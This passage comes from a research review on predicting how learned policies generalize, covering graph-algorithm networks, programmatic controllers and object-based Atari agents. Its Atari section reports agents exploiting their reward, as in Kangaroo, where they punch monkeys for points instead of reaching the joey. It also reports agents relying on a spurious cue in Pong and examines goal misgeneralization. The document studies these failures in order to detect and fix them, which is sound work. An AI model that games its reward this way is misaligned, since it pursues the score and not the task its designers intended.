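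A network can reproduce every hint and still learn the wrong rule. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, studied breadth-first search, which reaches all nodes one edge from the source, then all nodes two edges away, and so on. The hints list the nodes reached so far. In 6 of 23 training runs, the network matched every hint on all 6,000 training graphs but failed on long chains of dense clusters. After some correct steps, it began marking nodes before the search could have reached them, and soon it had marked the whole graph.

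The cause was an input that the search doesn't need, each node's number of neighbours divided by eight. In training, this value was at most 1.38 for 99 per cent of nodes and never exceeded 1.88, while every node in the clusters was at 1.88 or above. When Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi set the value by hand, one model went wrong after 48 steps at 1.6 and after two at 3.0. Holding it at 1.0 removed every failure. They therefore recommend comparing each input's range with its range in training. This check can show in advance which graphs are risky, but not which of the 23 runs will fail on them.

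They also removed the neighbour count and replaced averages over neighbours with sums, which grow with the number of neighbours. Fifteen of 23 runs then failed under the standard training method, compared with none for averages. This fits the theory of Wittig and colleagues, whose guarantee covers averages but not unlimited sums.

Checking ranges doesn't catch every failure. Some of the benchmark's own models, which don't receive the neighbour count, began to fail after a nearly fixed number of steps on both sparse and dense graphs, in one case at about step 18. Most CLRS-style test graphs are too shallow to reveal this, because the search ends before the failure begins.

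### Discrete states

In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) made it possible to check the learned rule itself. After every step, their network forces each node and edge into one of a small, fixed set of states. Each node accepts a message from exactly one neighbour. The network keeps edge lengths and other numbers separate from the states. It uses the numbers only to choose between neighbours whose states are equally good, and it can change them only through a few exact operations such as addition.

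A node's next state then depends only on its current state and one message, so there are finitely many cases. In breadth-first search, a node is either reached or unreached, and so is the node that sends its message, which gives four combinations to check for the nodes. A similar check covers the edges and the rule for choosing a neighbour. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova confirmed that their trained models matched the intended algorithms in every case. Since a larger graph introduces no new cases, the models must be correct on graphs of every size.

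In experiments, after being trained on graphs of at most 16 nodes, the discrete networks scored 100 per cent on six tasks with graphs of up to 1,600 nodes, averaged over five seeds. On shortest paths at 1,600 nodes, the better of two conventional networks got 84.5 per cent of the nodes right but never got every node in a graph right. Without the discrete states, the new design did no better than the conventional networks.

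The method's current design doesn't support some CLRS algorithms, for example because a node can't average its neighbours' values in a single step. Training isn't guaranteed to find the right rule, although the check shows whether it has. Training also relied on hints, which are available only if somebody already knows the algorithm.

When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained models to do breadth-first search without hints, none was perfect even on the validation graphs. They examined the best models and found that one with k states tended to use them to record each node's distance from the source, so it failed at distances greater than k. Anyone who had read this incorrect rule could have predicted where it would fail.

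## Do policies written as programs behave more predictably than neural ones?

A programmatic policy is a program, so people can read it directly, whereas Rodionov and Prokhorenkova had to force a network into discrete states before they could read its rule. Most programmatic policies are written in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small language whose basic commands suit one kind of task.

Karel is a domain-specific language for a robot on a grid. The robot can move forward one cell, turn left or right, and pick up or put down a marker. It can test whether the cells ahead and to either side are clear, and whether there is a marker where it stands. Programs combine these commands with `if`, `while` and `repeat`.

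Suppose the robot always starts training at the left end of an eight-cell row, facing right, and earns its reward by reaching the other end. Two very short programs do this perfectly, but they behave differently on other rows:

| Row | `repeat 7: move` | `while frontIsClear: move` |
|---|---|---|
| 8 cells (training) | stops in cell 8 | stops in cell 8 |
| 100 cells | stops in cell 8 | stops in cell 100 |
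| 100 cells, with a wall in cell 51 | stops in cell 8 | stops in cell 50 |
| 5 cells | reaches cell 5, then tries to move three more times | stops in cell 5 |

Anyone who can read the programs can fill in this table without running them. The counting program generalizes badly, but a reader can predict that it will stop exactly 92 cells short on the 100-cell row. The outcome on the five-cell row is harder to predict because the program makes the robot walk into the wall three times, and the result depends on how the simulator handles collisions. Predicting the consequences of a policy's actions therefore requires knowledge of the environment as well as the program.

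### How a search finds a program

A small edit can completely change what a program does, so gradient descent is hard to use on programs directly. Researchers have found several ways around this.

Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, introduced LEAPS, which searches for programs in a continuous vector space. They generated 50,000 random Karel programs and trained a network to compress programs into vectors and decode them again. The training encouraged programs that behave similarly to have similar vectors. To solve a task, LEAPS draws a batch of vectors, decodes them, runs the resulting programs, and draws the next batch from near the vectors whose programs earned the most reward.

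Other methods imitate a neural teacher. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) uses one such method, NDPS, to drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS. A person first writes a "sketch" that limits the form of the program. In this case, the sketch allowed programs that switch between several PID controllers, which are standard feedback rules that push a measurement towards a target. NDPS then trains a neural network to drive and searches for a program whose outputs match the network's. An imperfect program soon gets the car into situations that the network avoids, so NDPS keeps driving with the current program and adds the network's responses in those situations to the examples. Without this step, or without the sketch, twelve hours of searching found no program that could finish the race.

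One of the resulting programs controls the accelerator using only two of the car's 29 sensors. In simplified notation:

target = 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, otherwise 0.40

accelerator = 3.97 × (target − engine speed) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five gaps between target and engine speed) + 48.79 × (previous engine speed − engine speed)

If the engine speed has been steady at 0.40 and the car is on the centre line, the output is 3.97 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.20, or about 0.16. At the same steady speed away from the centre line, the output is zero. The same calculation works for any readings on any track.

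A program that imitates a poor driver will usually drive poorly too. PROPEL, which Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore alternates between improving the driver and improving the program that imitates it. It adds a neural correction to the current program, trains the correction with reinforcement learning, then searches for a new program that imitates the two combined.

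Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, used state machines, which switch between a few simple modes of behaviour. Their policy for leaving a tight parking space works like this:

1. Drive forwards and to the left until the car in front is within 0.31 units.
2. Reverse to the right until the car behind is within 0.33 units, then return to step 1.
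3. Once there is room to leave, drive forwards and to the right until the car is parallel to the lane.

The policy repeats the first two steps as often as necessary, so in principle it also works in tighter spaces that need more manoeuvres than any in training. Inala and colleagues call this inductive generalization. Their teacher plans manoeuvres using exact equations for the car's motion, and training pushes the teacher towards strategies that a state machine can copy.

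### The original claims

All four studies reported that programs generalized better than neural policies. In the NDPS experiments, the neural network was faster on its training tracks but crashed on all four new ones, while the programs completed them all. Verma and colleagues evaluated PROPEL by training policies on each of five tracks, with 25 seeds per track, and testing them on the other four. The programs usually completed a lap in 10 of the 20 combinations of training and test track, and the neural policies did so in two.

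LEAPS found programs for climbing stairs on a 12-by-12 grid and escaping a maze on an 8-by-8 grid, and both programs kept a perfect score on 100-by-100 grids. The neural policies scored close to zero on the larger grids. One of them took the whole grid as its input and couldn't run on a larger one, so Trivedi and colleagues retrained it from scratch on the larger grids. Its score therefore reflects a failure to learn and doesn't show how well it generalizes.

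LEAPS did worse on other tasks. In Harvester, where the robot has to collect a marker from every cell, the average score fell from 0.45 on the small grid to zero on the large one. In TopOff, where it has to add a marker to each one it finds, the score fell from 0.81 to 0.21. Both failures are easy to foresee from the code that Trivedi and colleagues print, because the Harvester program is a fixed list of actions with no loops and the TopOff program repeats its behaviour only three times.

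### A fairer comparison

In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that these comparisons had changed several things at once. The programs used fewer inputs than most of the networks, and in the racing experiments they also drove more slowly. To separate these effects, the researchers repeated the tasks with simpler networks, sparser inputs and rewards that encouraged more caution.

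In racing, the reward at each moment was

β × (speed along the track) − (speed across the track) − (speed × distance from the centre line)

The original experiments used β = 1. Rajabpour and colleagues halved it, making speed less valuable relative to staying near the centre. The table gives average lap times in minutes and seconds, and the brackets show how many of the networks that had learned the training track also completed the new one.

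| Track | NDPS program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed after 1,608 m | 1:48 (10 of 13) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed after 1,902 m | 1:54 (9 of 13) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed after 1,688 m | 3:13 (4 of 4) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed after 3,232 m | 2:46 (4 of 4) |

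Rajabpour and colleagues report results of 76 per cent for G-Track-2 and 69 per cent for E-Road, but these are shares of the 13 networks that learned to complete G-Track-1, out of 30 that they trained. As shares of all 30, they are 33 and 30 per cent. Only four of 15 networks learned Aalborg. The results for the original reward also come from the 2018 study, which trained just three networks, so other differences in training might explain part of the improvement.

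For Karel, they trained a small, fully connected network that received the same perceptions as the LEAPS programs, plus the robot's last action. The table also includes a network from the original study with the same perceptions and a built-in memory. Each cell gives the average score on the small training grid, followed by the score on a 100-by-100 grid.

| Task | LEAPS program | Network with memory | Small network with last action |
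|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.13 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

The small network matched or beat the programs on every task, although it still failed at Harvester on the large grid, where it scored 0.04. The time limit of 10,000 steps doesn't explain a score that low. Collecting a marker takes at least one move and one pick-up, so a perfect policy could still have cleared about half of the grid.

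Parking was difficult for both kinds of policy. In training, the gap between the parked cars was 12 to 13.5 units, and in testing it was 11 to 12. Each policy faced 100 starting positions in both settings:

| | State machines (30 seeds) | Neural networks (15 seeds) |
|---|---|---|
| Solved all 100 training cases | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Solved all 100 test cases | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |
| Average success in training | 26% | 86% |
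| Average success in testing | 16% | 18% |

The networks did slightly better on average in the tighter spaces, but only state machines solved every test case. Most searches for a state machine didn't find one that worked even in training.

### What the program form itself contributed

In racing, much of the programs' apparent advantage seems to have come from slower driving. Sparse inputs can't explain the networks' improvement, because the networks still received all 29 sensor readings. The PROPEL results also suggest that caution matters. PROPEL started from a simple handwritten program that never crashed on any of the five tracks. That program took over three times as long to complete G-Track as the one PROPEL produced. When PROPEL started from a neural policy instead, 92 per cent of its programs crashed on Alpine-2, compared with 16 per cent when it started from the handwritten program.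 Some of PROPEL's reliability therefore came from the handwritten program.

Speed may not be the whole explanation. The NDPS programs were faster than the cautious networks on G-Track-1, and all three programs completed both new tracks, whereas some of the networks crashed. On the Aalborg group of tracks, though, the cautious networks were faster than the programs and just as reliable. With so few runs, it is hard to tell whether writing the policy as a program made a difference in itself.

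In Karel, the choice of inputs mattered a great deal but wasn't enough by itself, since the network with memory had the same perceptions as the programs and still did badly. Combining sparse inputs with a simpler network and a record of the last action worked.

Sparse inputs also make a network easier to predict. The perceptions amount to four yes-or-no tests, which have 16 possible combinations. With five possible last actions, the small network can receive only about 80 different inputs. One could list its response to each, much as Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked every case for their discrete networks. A larger grid adds no new inputs, so the list would describe how the network behaves there too. This predictability comes from the inputs, so a program that read the whole grid could lack it.

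Whatever programs themselves contribute probably comes more from loops and data structures. Decision trees are programs too, but they have no loops, and in the LEAPS experiments they scored no more than 0.10 on the larger grids. Rajabpour and colleagues suggest testing agents on problems that need a stack or a queue, which neural networks find hard to learn. Their example is a maze with wide corridors, where following a wall doesn't work. They used a language model to propose and revise Python programs, and after 21 rounds it produced breadth-first search, which finds a shortest path on a map of any size. This program scored perfectly on both 20-by-20 and 100-by-100 mazes, while a neural network with memory scored about 0.1 on each.

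However, this comparison has the same flaw that Rajabpour and colleagues found in earlier comparisons. The Python program reads the position of the goal and every wall, while the network apparently sensed only the cells around it. The experiment is good evidence that a search can find a general algorithm, but it is weak evidence that a network given the same information could not learn one.

### What reading and proof can establish

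Even if networks can generalize as well as programs, programs may still be easier to predict, because someone can work out what a short program will do in a whole class of situations without trying each one. Running a policy in a simulator doesn't favour either kind, since both can run there. If the simulator contains the situations in question, running the policy there also isn't predicting its behaviour in advance.

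There is some evidence that people can understand such programs. When Trivedi and colleagues asked non-experts to improve LEAPS programs on three tasks, three edits raised the average reward by 97 per cent and five raised it by 125 per cent. This is only indirect evidence about whether people can predict a program's behaviour, because improving a program is a different task from forecasting what it will do on an unfamiliar grid.

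Proofs are more direct. For the accelerator program above, Verma and colleagues proved that if the engine speed has changed by less than 0.006 in total over the last few readings, two consecutive accelerator commands will differ by less than 0.49. The program is short enough to check this by hand:

- The term for changes in engine speed can shift by at most 48.79 × 0.006, or about 0.293.
- If the car crosses the 0.001 boundary, the target changes by 0.04, which adds 3.97 × 0.04, or about 0.159.
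- The change in the latest engine speed adds at most 3.97 × 0.006, or about 0.024.
- The sum of the last five gaps adds about 0.002.

The total is 0.478, just below the limit. The result holds on every track, including ones that nobody has built yet.

Software can find such proofs automatically. Z3, a program that checks whether a logical statement can ever be false, took 0.49 seconds to prove a similar property of a PROPEL program. It proved that if engine speed changes by less than 0.003 in total, consecutive commands differ by less than 0.63. In 2018, Verma and colleagues knew of no tool that could verify the neural driver in a reasonable time. Researchers had tested one leading verifier on networks up to 300 units wide, and the driver had three layers of 600 units each.

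But a guarantee of smooth acceleration doesn't imply that the car will stay on the track. PROPEL's programs usually crashed in half of the combinations of training and test track. Predicting a crash would also require the track's shape and a model of the car's motion. Even with both, an exact forecast may be impossible, because Verma and colleagues found that TORCS could give different results for repeated runs with the same seed. The equations that Inala and colleagues used for parking avoid this problem, but few real environments have exact equations.

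Perception also limits how predictable a program's behaviour is. In Karel, `frontIsClear` is always correct because the simulator supplies the answer. On a real robot, a neural network might have to judge from a camera image whether the way is clear. The program would be just as readable, but nobody could tell from it whether the robot would stop at an unfamiliar kind of wall.

Program size also matters. The LEAPS training programs averaged 18 tokens (words or symbols), and the state machines that Inala and colleagues needed had at most four modes. They expect larger machines to be difficult to learn, because the number of possible structures grows exponentially with the number of modes. Larger programs are presumably also harder to read and verify.

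### Controllers written by language models

Language models can now write much longer controllers in ordinary Python. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) applied this to a simulation of hot steel rolling, in which a heated slab passes repeatedly between rollers until it is thin enough. Before each pass, the controller chooses how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the controllers and revised them using detailed results from eight simulated jobs.

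Siboni and colleagues then used Z3 to prove that none of 174 controllers ever outputs a pass that would make the slab too thin, exceed the permitted reduction or remove a negative amount. They also tested the controllers on 42 jobs outside the range used in the search. The controller with the best search score stalled on five jobs, while a simple handwritten controller stalled on two.

One of the five jobs was to roll a slab from 100 mm down to 2 mm, and the failure unfolded like this:

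1. The slab reached a thickness of 5.400015 mm, leaving 3.400015 mm to remove.
2. The largest permitted reduction was 3.4 mm. The controller makes a final pass only if the remaining amount is within this limit, and it was over by 0.000015 mm.
3. The controller therefore used its ordinary rule, which asked for a reduction of about 0.5 mm.
4. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so the slab didn't change.
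5. The controller received the same measurements again and made the same choice until it ran out of passes.

The three proofs were correct, but none of them showed that the controller would make progress. Siboni and colleagues note that one extra line in the specification would have caught the problem, by requiring the controller to remove at least 1 mm whenever at least that much remains and the rules allow a 1 mm reduction. Everything needed to predict the failure was available beforehand in the controller's code and the simulator's rules, but the researchers discovered it by testing. A readable program is of limited use for forecasting if nobody thinks to check the relevant property.

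The proofs also covered only part of each controller's behaviour. For example, Siboni and colleagues tried to check that a controller never removes less from a thicker slab, other things being equal. Z3 could neither prove nor disprove this for any of the 174 controllers, because their code used features that the translation into logic didn't support. A bug in an earlier version of the translator made it report false proofs of this property for 63 of them. The best controller also contains a branch that can never run, which a reader could easily mistake for part of its behaviour.

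Controllers' average scores on familiar jobs predicted their average scores on unfamiliar ones fairly well, without any reading of code. The rank correlation was 0.94 among 156 controllers from one set of searches. This helps in choosing a controller, but it wouldn't have revealed that the best one would stall. A safer approach was to choose four controllers with complementary strengths, simulate all four on each new job and use the best result. One such group completed all 42 jobs and another completed 41. This approach requires an accurate simulator, and it tests the controllers on each job instead of predicting their behaviour in advance.

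In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) kept the task the same but changed the physics. Their language model wrote controllers for Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird falls under gravity, rises when it flaps, and has to pass through gaps between pipes. They took the best controller from each of three runs on the normal game and tested it under eight changes. Without any adjustment, all three survived the full 20,000 steps under stronger gravity, air resistance, a sudden increase in gravity partway through, and narrower gaps.

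When a controller failed, Ahmed and colleagues refitted only the numbers in its code, such as thresholds. This restored full survival in three of five cases and improved the other two. It didn't restore successful play when they reversed gravity, which they say would need a change to the program's structure. Someone who had read the code might have predicted this. If the code makes the bird flap when it is too low, refitting can change how low is too low, but it can't make the bird flap when it is too high.

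It is harder to predict before the search what program a language model will write. Ahmed and colleagues also used their method on six Atari games, and in 28 per cent of episodes the score fell by more than a quarter from the previous episode, so they kept the best controller from each run. In the steel-rolling study, only one of 52 searches found the controller with the highest score, which was also the one that stalled.

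The game controllers also can't work from pixels, so they depend on separate software to supply the positions and speeds of objects. Anyone forecasting their behaviour from the code has to assume that this information will still be correct when the game changes.

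## Do objects and relations reveal in advance how a game-playing agent will fail?

The Flappy Bird controllers needed separate software to locate the bird and the pipes. Neurosymbolic agents, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols such as lists of objects or logical rules, build that step in. If an agent can respond only to a few named objects and relations, a forecaster has far fewer possible causes of its behaviour to consider than with an agent that takes every pixel as input.

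### From the screen to an action

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built such agents for nine Atari video games. They call them SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck agents. A concept bottleneck is a stage at which everything a model knows about its input has to take the form of quantities with a human meaning. SCoBots work in three steps:

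1. An object extractor turns the last few frames into a list of objects, each with a type, position, previous position, size, colour and orientation.
2. Formulas chosen by a person turn this list into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A decision tree compares these numbers with thresholds, one at a time, until it reaches an action.

In Skiing, for example, one path through the tree ends in "right" because the horizontal distance between the skier and the left-hand flag is more than 15 pixels.

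The second step matters because each test in the tree uses a single number, so the tree can't subtract one position from another. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the tree agents did worse on six of the nine games. Neural agents with the same object lists did noticeably worse on only one, presumably because a network can compute distances itself.

A small neural network first learns to choose actions from the relations, and an algorithm called VIPER then builds the tree to imitate that network. A person can guide the training by deleting objects, relations or actions that seem irrelevant, or by adding rewards. The guided agents scored higher than ordinary image-based ones on seven of the nine games, although in Kangaroo and Skiing they also had extra rewards.

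### What the agent cannot react to

The whole policy is a chain of functions:

action = tree(relations(objects(screen)))

If two screens produce the same relations, the agent must choose the same action on both, however different they look. Delfosse and colleagues left colour out of the guided SCoBots' inputs for all nine games, so changing the colours on the screen can't change the agents' moves as long as the extractor still finds the same objects in the same places. We can predict this without reading the tree. The unguided agents do receive colours, so making the same prediction for them would require checking that no branch of the tree uses one.

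Leaving out an input makes an agent's behaviour predictable, whether or not the input is useful. In Ms. Pac-Man, colour distinguishes dangerous ghosts from ones the player can eat. Before training an agent without access to colour, or to anything else that tells the ghosts apart, one could predict that it would treat both kinds alike.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on recoloured games. When the paddle and ball in Breakout turned red, the average score of an image-based agent fell from 391 to 4. Two of the object-based agents scored 38 and 21 on the ordinary game, and the same on the recoloured one. In Boxing, making the player red cut the image-based agent's score from 99 to −1, while the same two object-based agents stayed at 87 and 51. These two agents were much worse than the image-based agent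 at ordinary Breakout, but their response to new colours was easier to predict.

These experiments barely test the condition on the extractor. The agents got their objects from OCAtari, a tool that reads positions from the game's memory, so new colours on the screen could not cause extraction errors.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down, each trying to hit a ball past the other's paddle, and the first to reach 21 points wins. SCoBots without guidance learned to play well, with an average lead of 17.2 points, compared with 14.6 for a human reference and −20.7 for random play.

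The tree gave a surprising explanation for this success. On the path that Delfosse and colleagues examined, the agent chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They then found that the opponent is programmed to follow the ball with a slight delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were 99.6 per cent correlated. The ball also flickers on screen, which may have made the paddle a more reliable guide.

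Heat maps had not revealed this. They show which parts of the screen most affect a network's decision, but not how the network uses those parts. For image-based Pong agents, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, so a person would reasonably conclude that the agent was watching the ball and trying to get it past the opponent.

Once someone has read the tree, it is possible to work out where the two candidate rules part:

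| Situation | Stay level with the ball | Stay level with the opponent's paddle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | returns most balls | returns most balls |
| Opponent invisible but still playing | returns most balls | has nothing to follow |
| Opponent stands still after each shot | returns most balls | returns only balls that arrive near the height of the idle paddle |

Delfosse and colleagues tested both changes. They report that they read the tree first, then built the altered games "to validate these findings further". When the opponent was hidden, the performance of both SCoBots and image-based agents fell to about the level of random play.

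This seems to count as a successful advance prediction, although an informal one, since Delfosse and colleagues don't report having written down an expected score. The tree alone was enough to predict that the agent would fail, and why, but not what it would score. When the opponent disappears from the object list, the software still has to substitute some number for the missing distance, and the agent's exact movements depend on that number.

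To repair the agents, Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the list of objects. Agents trained this way averaged 17.5 on ordinary Pong and could also play with the opponent hidden, since hiding it did not change their inputs. They won by hitting steep shots that were hard for the opponent to reach. Keeping the opponent in the list and adding a reward for staying level with the ball also produced agents that did not rely on the opponent.

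Anyone with a list of objects can measure which of them move together before training, so the 99.6 per cent correlation was available in advance. They can then expect that an agent might use one of the correlated objects in place of the other. With pixels alone, it is much less obvious what to compare. The correlation doesn't settle which of the two objects the agent will use, and somebody had to read the tree to find out.

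### Does the reading carry over to other agents?

In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) released a set of modified Atari games and tested agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Their image-based agents scored 16.0 on ordinary Pong but −12.6 when the opponent stood still after its shots. Agents trained on this version reached 18.1, so the drop was not simply because the altered game was harder.

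Blüml and colleagues repeated the test with a wider range of image-based agents, all trained on the ordinary game:

| Player | Ordinary Pong | Opponent idle after its shots |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| People with 10–15 minutes' practice | −15 | −12 |

Five of the six agents collapsed, as someone who had read the SCoBots tree might have predicted. They still did slightly better than random play, perhaps because they returned balls that came back near the idle paddle. IMPALA, which uses a larger network and a different training method, lost only three points. A version of PPO that saw the screen with the background removed fell only from 18 to 12, even though it could still see the opponent.

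A tree therefore allows a firm prediction only about the agent that uses it. For other agents trained on the same game, it suggests a failure worth testing for. The same is true of the network that a tree imitates, because the tree may be an imperfect copy.

### A tree without a copy

SYMPOL avoids the copying step by training a decision tree directly with gradient descent. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) presents it as a way to get readable policies "without information loss" and includes a case study on detecting goal misgeneralization. The case study uses DistShift, a small gridworld where the agent has to reach a goal square without stepping into lava.

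In the basic version of DistShift, the goal and the lava are always in the same places. An agent that has learned a fixed route earns as much reward as one that looks for the goal, much as "go right" and "get the coin" were equivalent in CoinRun. If the agent's policy is a decision tree, reading the tree can distinguish the two without moving anything. If no branch tests where the goal is, moving the goal can't change what the agent decides in an otherwise identical view, and it will reach the new position only by luck. If no branch tests for lava, the agent will walk into any lava placed on its route. Marton's case study also covers randomized layouts, using both the original tree and one retrained for them.

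This kind of check is easier than the one in Pong, where a reader had to know something about how the opponent moves to notice that one input in the tree was standing in for another. In DistShift, a reader would only need to search the tree for the goal and find that it isn't there.

### Easier games, lower scores

It is harder to predict what happens when the rules of a game change. Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 17 Atari games with one to four changes each, most of them meant to make the game easier or keep it equally difficult. Some changed only the game's appearance, while others removed enemies, stopped moving objects or rearranged a maze.

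To check that people could easily cope with the changes, they ran an online study. The final data cover 128 participants, who each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played its original version for 15 minutes and a changed version for another 15. Average scores rose from the original to the changed version in 13 of the 15 games, usually by a lot. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze.

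The comparison flatters people somewhat. They always played the changed version second, so they had more practice by then, and the sample instruction page for Freeway told them that all the cars would be stopped. Many were also poor at the original games, which left them room to improve. Even so, practice seems an unlikely explanation for the size of some gaps. The table shows average scores before and after four of the changes, for people, an image-based PPO agent and the two object-based agents from the recolouring tests:

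| Change | People | Image-based PPO | Object-based agent 1 | Object-based agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 38 → 38 | 21 → 21 |
| Boxing: player turns red | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 87 → 87 | 51 → 51 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks stop moving | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 2,821 → 60 | 1,931 → 70 |
| Freeway: cars stop moving | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 31 → 0 | 30 → 41 |

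Object lists protected agents against new colours but usually not against new gameplay. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop in score of any agent in the study, at 20 per cent, and lost less than 30 per cent on nine of the 15 games that people also played. On most gameplay changes, however, all the object-based agents lost a large part of their score. IMPALA, which works from pixels, still averaged above the human expert level on the changed games, so the most readable agents did not have the highest absolute scores.

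The chain of functions removes a new colour at its first or second step, so the colour never reaches the tree. But when ice blocks stop moving, the tree receives speeds and distances whose values or combinations were rare in training. A forecaster then has to know what the policy does with the new numbers, because the argument from missing inputs no longer applies.

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a road and gets a point for each crossing, so stopping the cars should make the game trivial. Two object-based agents both scored about 30 on the original game, but when the cars were stopped, one never crossed and the other's score rose. A policy that waits for an approaching car to pass would wait forever in front of a parked one, while a policy that moves up whenever there is a gap would get across. Knowing that an agent is object-based isn't enough to tell which policy it has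 learned. A reader might be able to tell from a decision tree of its policy, but Blüml and colleagues found the failures by running the agents, so their study doesn't measure how many a reader would have predicted.

In at least one game, Kangaroo, the failure looks easy to foresee. The player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to her captured joey. Delfosse and colleagues had noticed that punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points than climbing, and that agents tend to learn to do that. Such an agent will score nothing if there are no monkeys. When Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts, PPO's score dropped from 13,525 to zero, and the object-based agents also scored zero. Human scores rose from 460 to 2,431.

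The problem in Kangaroo differs somewhat from the one in Pong. The Kangaroo agents were pursuing what the game rewarded, so the fault lies in the reward rather than in how they generalized from it. When Delfosse and colleagues gave guided SCoBots an extra reward for progress towards the joey, the agents completed the level. A score of zero in the safe version also needs careful interpretation. In the 2024 HackAtari experiments, PPO agents trained on that version scored zero too, probably because they never reached the joey by chance and so had no reward to learn from.

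### What "left of" means

Reading a rule helps only if the reader knows what its symbols refer to. Connecting a symbol to what it is supposed to describe is called grounding. In SCoBots, a person writes the formulas for relations, so "vertical distance" means exactly what it appears to mean. Grounding is harder for less precise concepts.

*GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) uses "left of" to show that a spatial relation can need a different definition in each game. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder is useful only if the player is on the same platform. In Seaquest, a submarine game, a diver can be to the player's right at any depth. In Skiing, the relation depends on the player's position relative to the midpoint between two flags. Earlier agents of this type relied on experts to write a separate definition for each game.

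GRAIL learns the definitions by playing. Its policy contains readable rules, such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder", and each relation has a small neural network that reports how true it is:

truth of "left of" = f((x₁ − x₂) / width, (y₁ − y₂) / height), a number between 0 and 1

Here (x₁, y₁) is the player's position, (x₂, y₂) is the other object's, and width and height are the screen's dimensions. Because f receives only differences, moving both objects by the same amount can't change its output. This is another prediction that follows from leaving out an input.

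If reward is the only guide, the names carry no guarantee. Shindo and colleagues point out that nothing in the learning process itself prevents "left" and "right" from swapping meanings, in which case someone who read the rules would predict the wrong moves. To discourage this, they ask a language model to write a generic definition of each relation as a short piece of code. During training, they compare the learned function with this definition on a grid of possible offsets and penalize disagreement:

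total loss = ordinary loss + c · (1 − γ · t/T) · disagreement

The constant c sets the strength of the penalty, and t/T is the fraction of training completed. If γ is 1, the penalty fades to zero by the end of training, so the agent starts near the everyday meaning and can then adapt it to the game. Too strong a penalty would keep the agent close to a generic definition that doesn't suit the game, and too weak a penalty could leave the symbol meaningless.

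The learned meanings differed between games. In Kangaroo, "left of" covered horizontal bands along each platform. In Skiing, it covered a region running diagonally above each flag, since a skier has to start turning before reaching it. GRAIL matched or outperformed agents with handwritten definitions in simplified games without enemies, but a forecaster who relied on the dictionary meaning of "left of" would get some of the skier's turns wrong. Each learned meaning is a function with only two inputs, so the forecaster can plot its value for every possible offset, as Shindo and colleagues do, and use the plot instead of the name.

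In the full games, a second policy that reads pixels shares control with the rules:

action probabilities = β · (neural policy) + (1 − β) · (rule policy)

The weight β can change from moment to moment. Whenever it is above zero, a new colour on the screen can affect the agent's choice even if no rule mentions colour. Only the rule-based part of the agent is then guaranteed to ignore colour.

The remaining step is extracting objects from pixels, and GRAIL also takes its objects from OCAtari. Delfosse and colleagues simulated an imperfect extractor by removing 5 per cent of objects and adding random errors of a few pixels to object positions. Neural agents trained with these errors learned about as well as those trained without them on every game except Kangaroo.

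Random errors are a mild test, however, because they are the same in training and afterwards. An extractor that has learned to find a green paddle might miss a red one in every frame, and the tree would receive a wrong list each time. According to Delfosse and colleagues, learned extractors can replace OCAtari once an agent is trained, but with some loss of performance. A forecast for an unfamiliar screen then also depends on what the extractor will output, as with the robot that uses a camera image to determine whether its way is clear.

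## Can a trained network's internals show what it will do on new inputs?

SCoBots have readable decision trees because their designers built them in. An ordinary network has no such tree, but researchers can record its internal activity after training and look for recognizable patterns. If the patterns on familiar inputs show which rule the network has learned, researchers can use them to help predict what it will do on unfamiliar ones.

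### Attention patterns in the bracket models

Li and colleagues tried this with their 270 bracket classifiers. On unfamiliar strings such as `))((`, some classifiers followed the counting rule and others followed the nesting rule.

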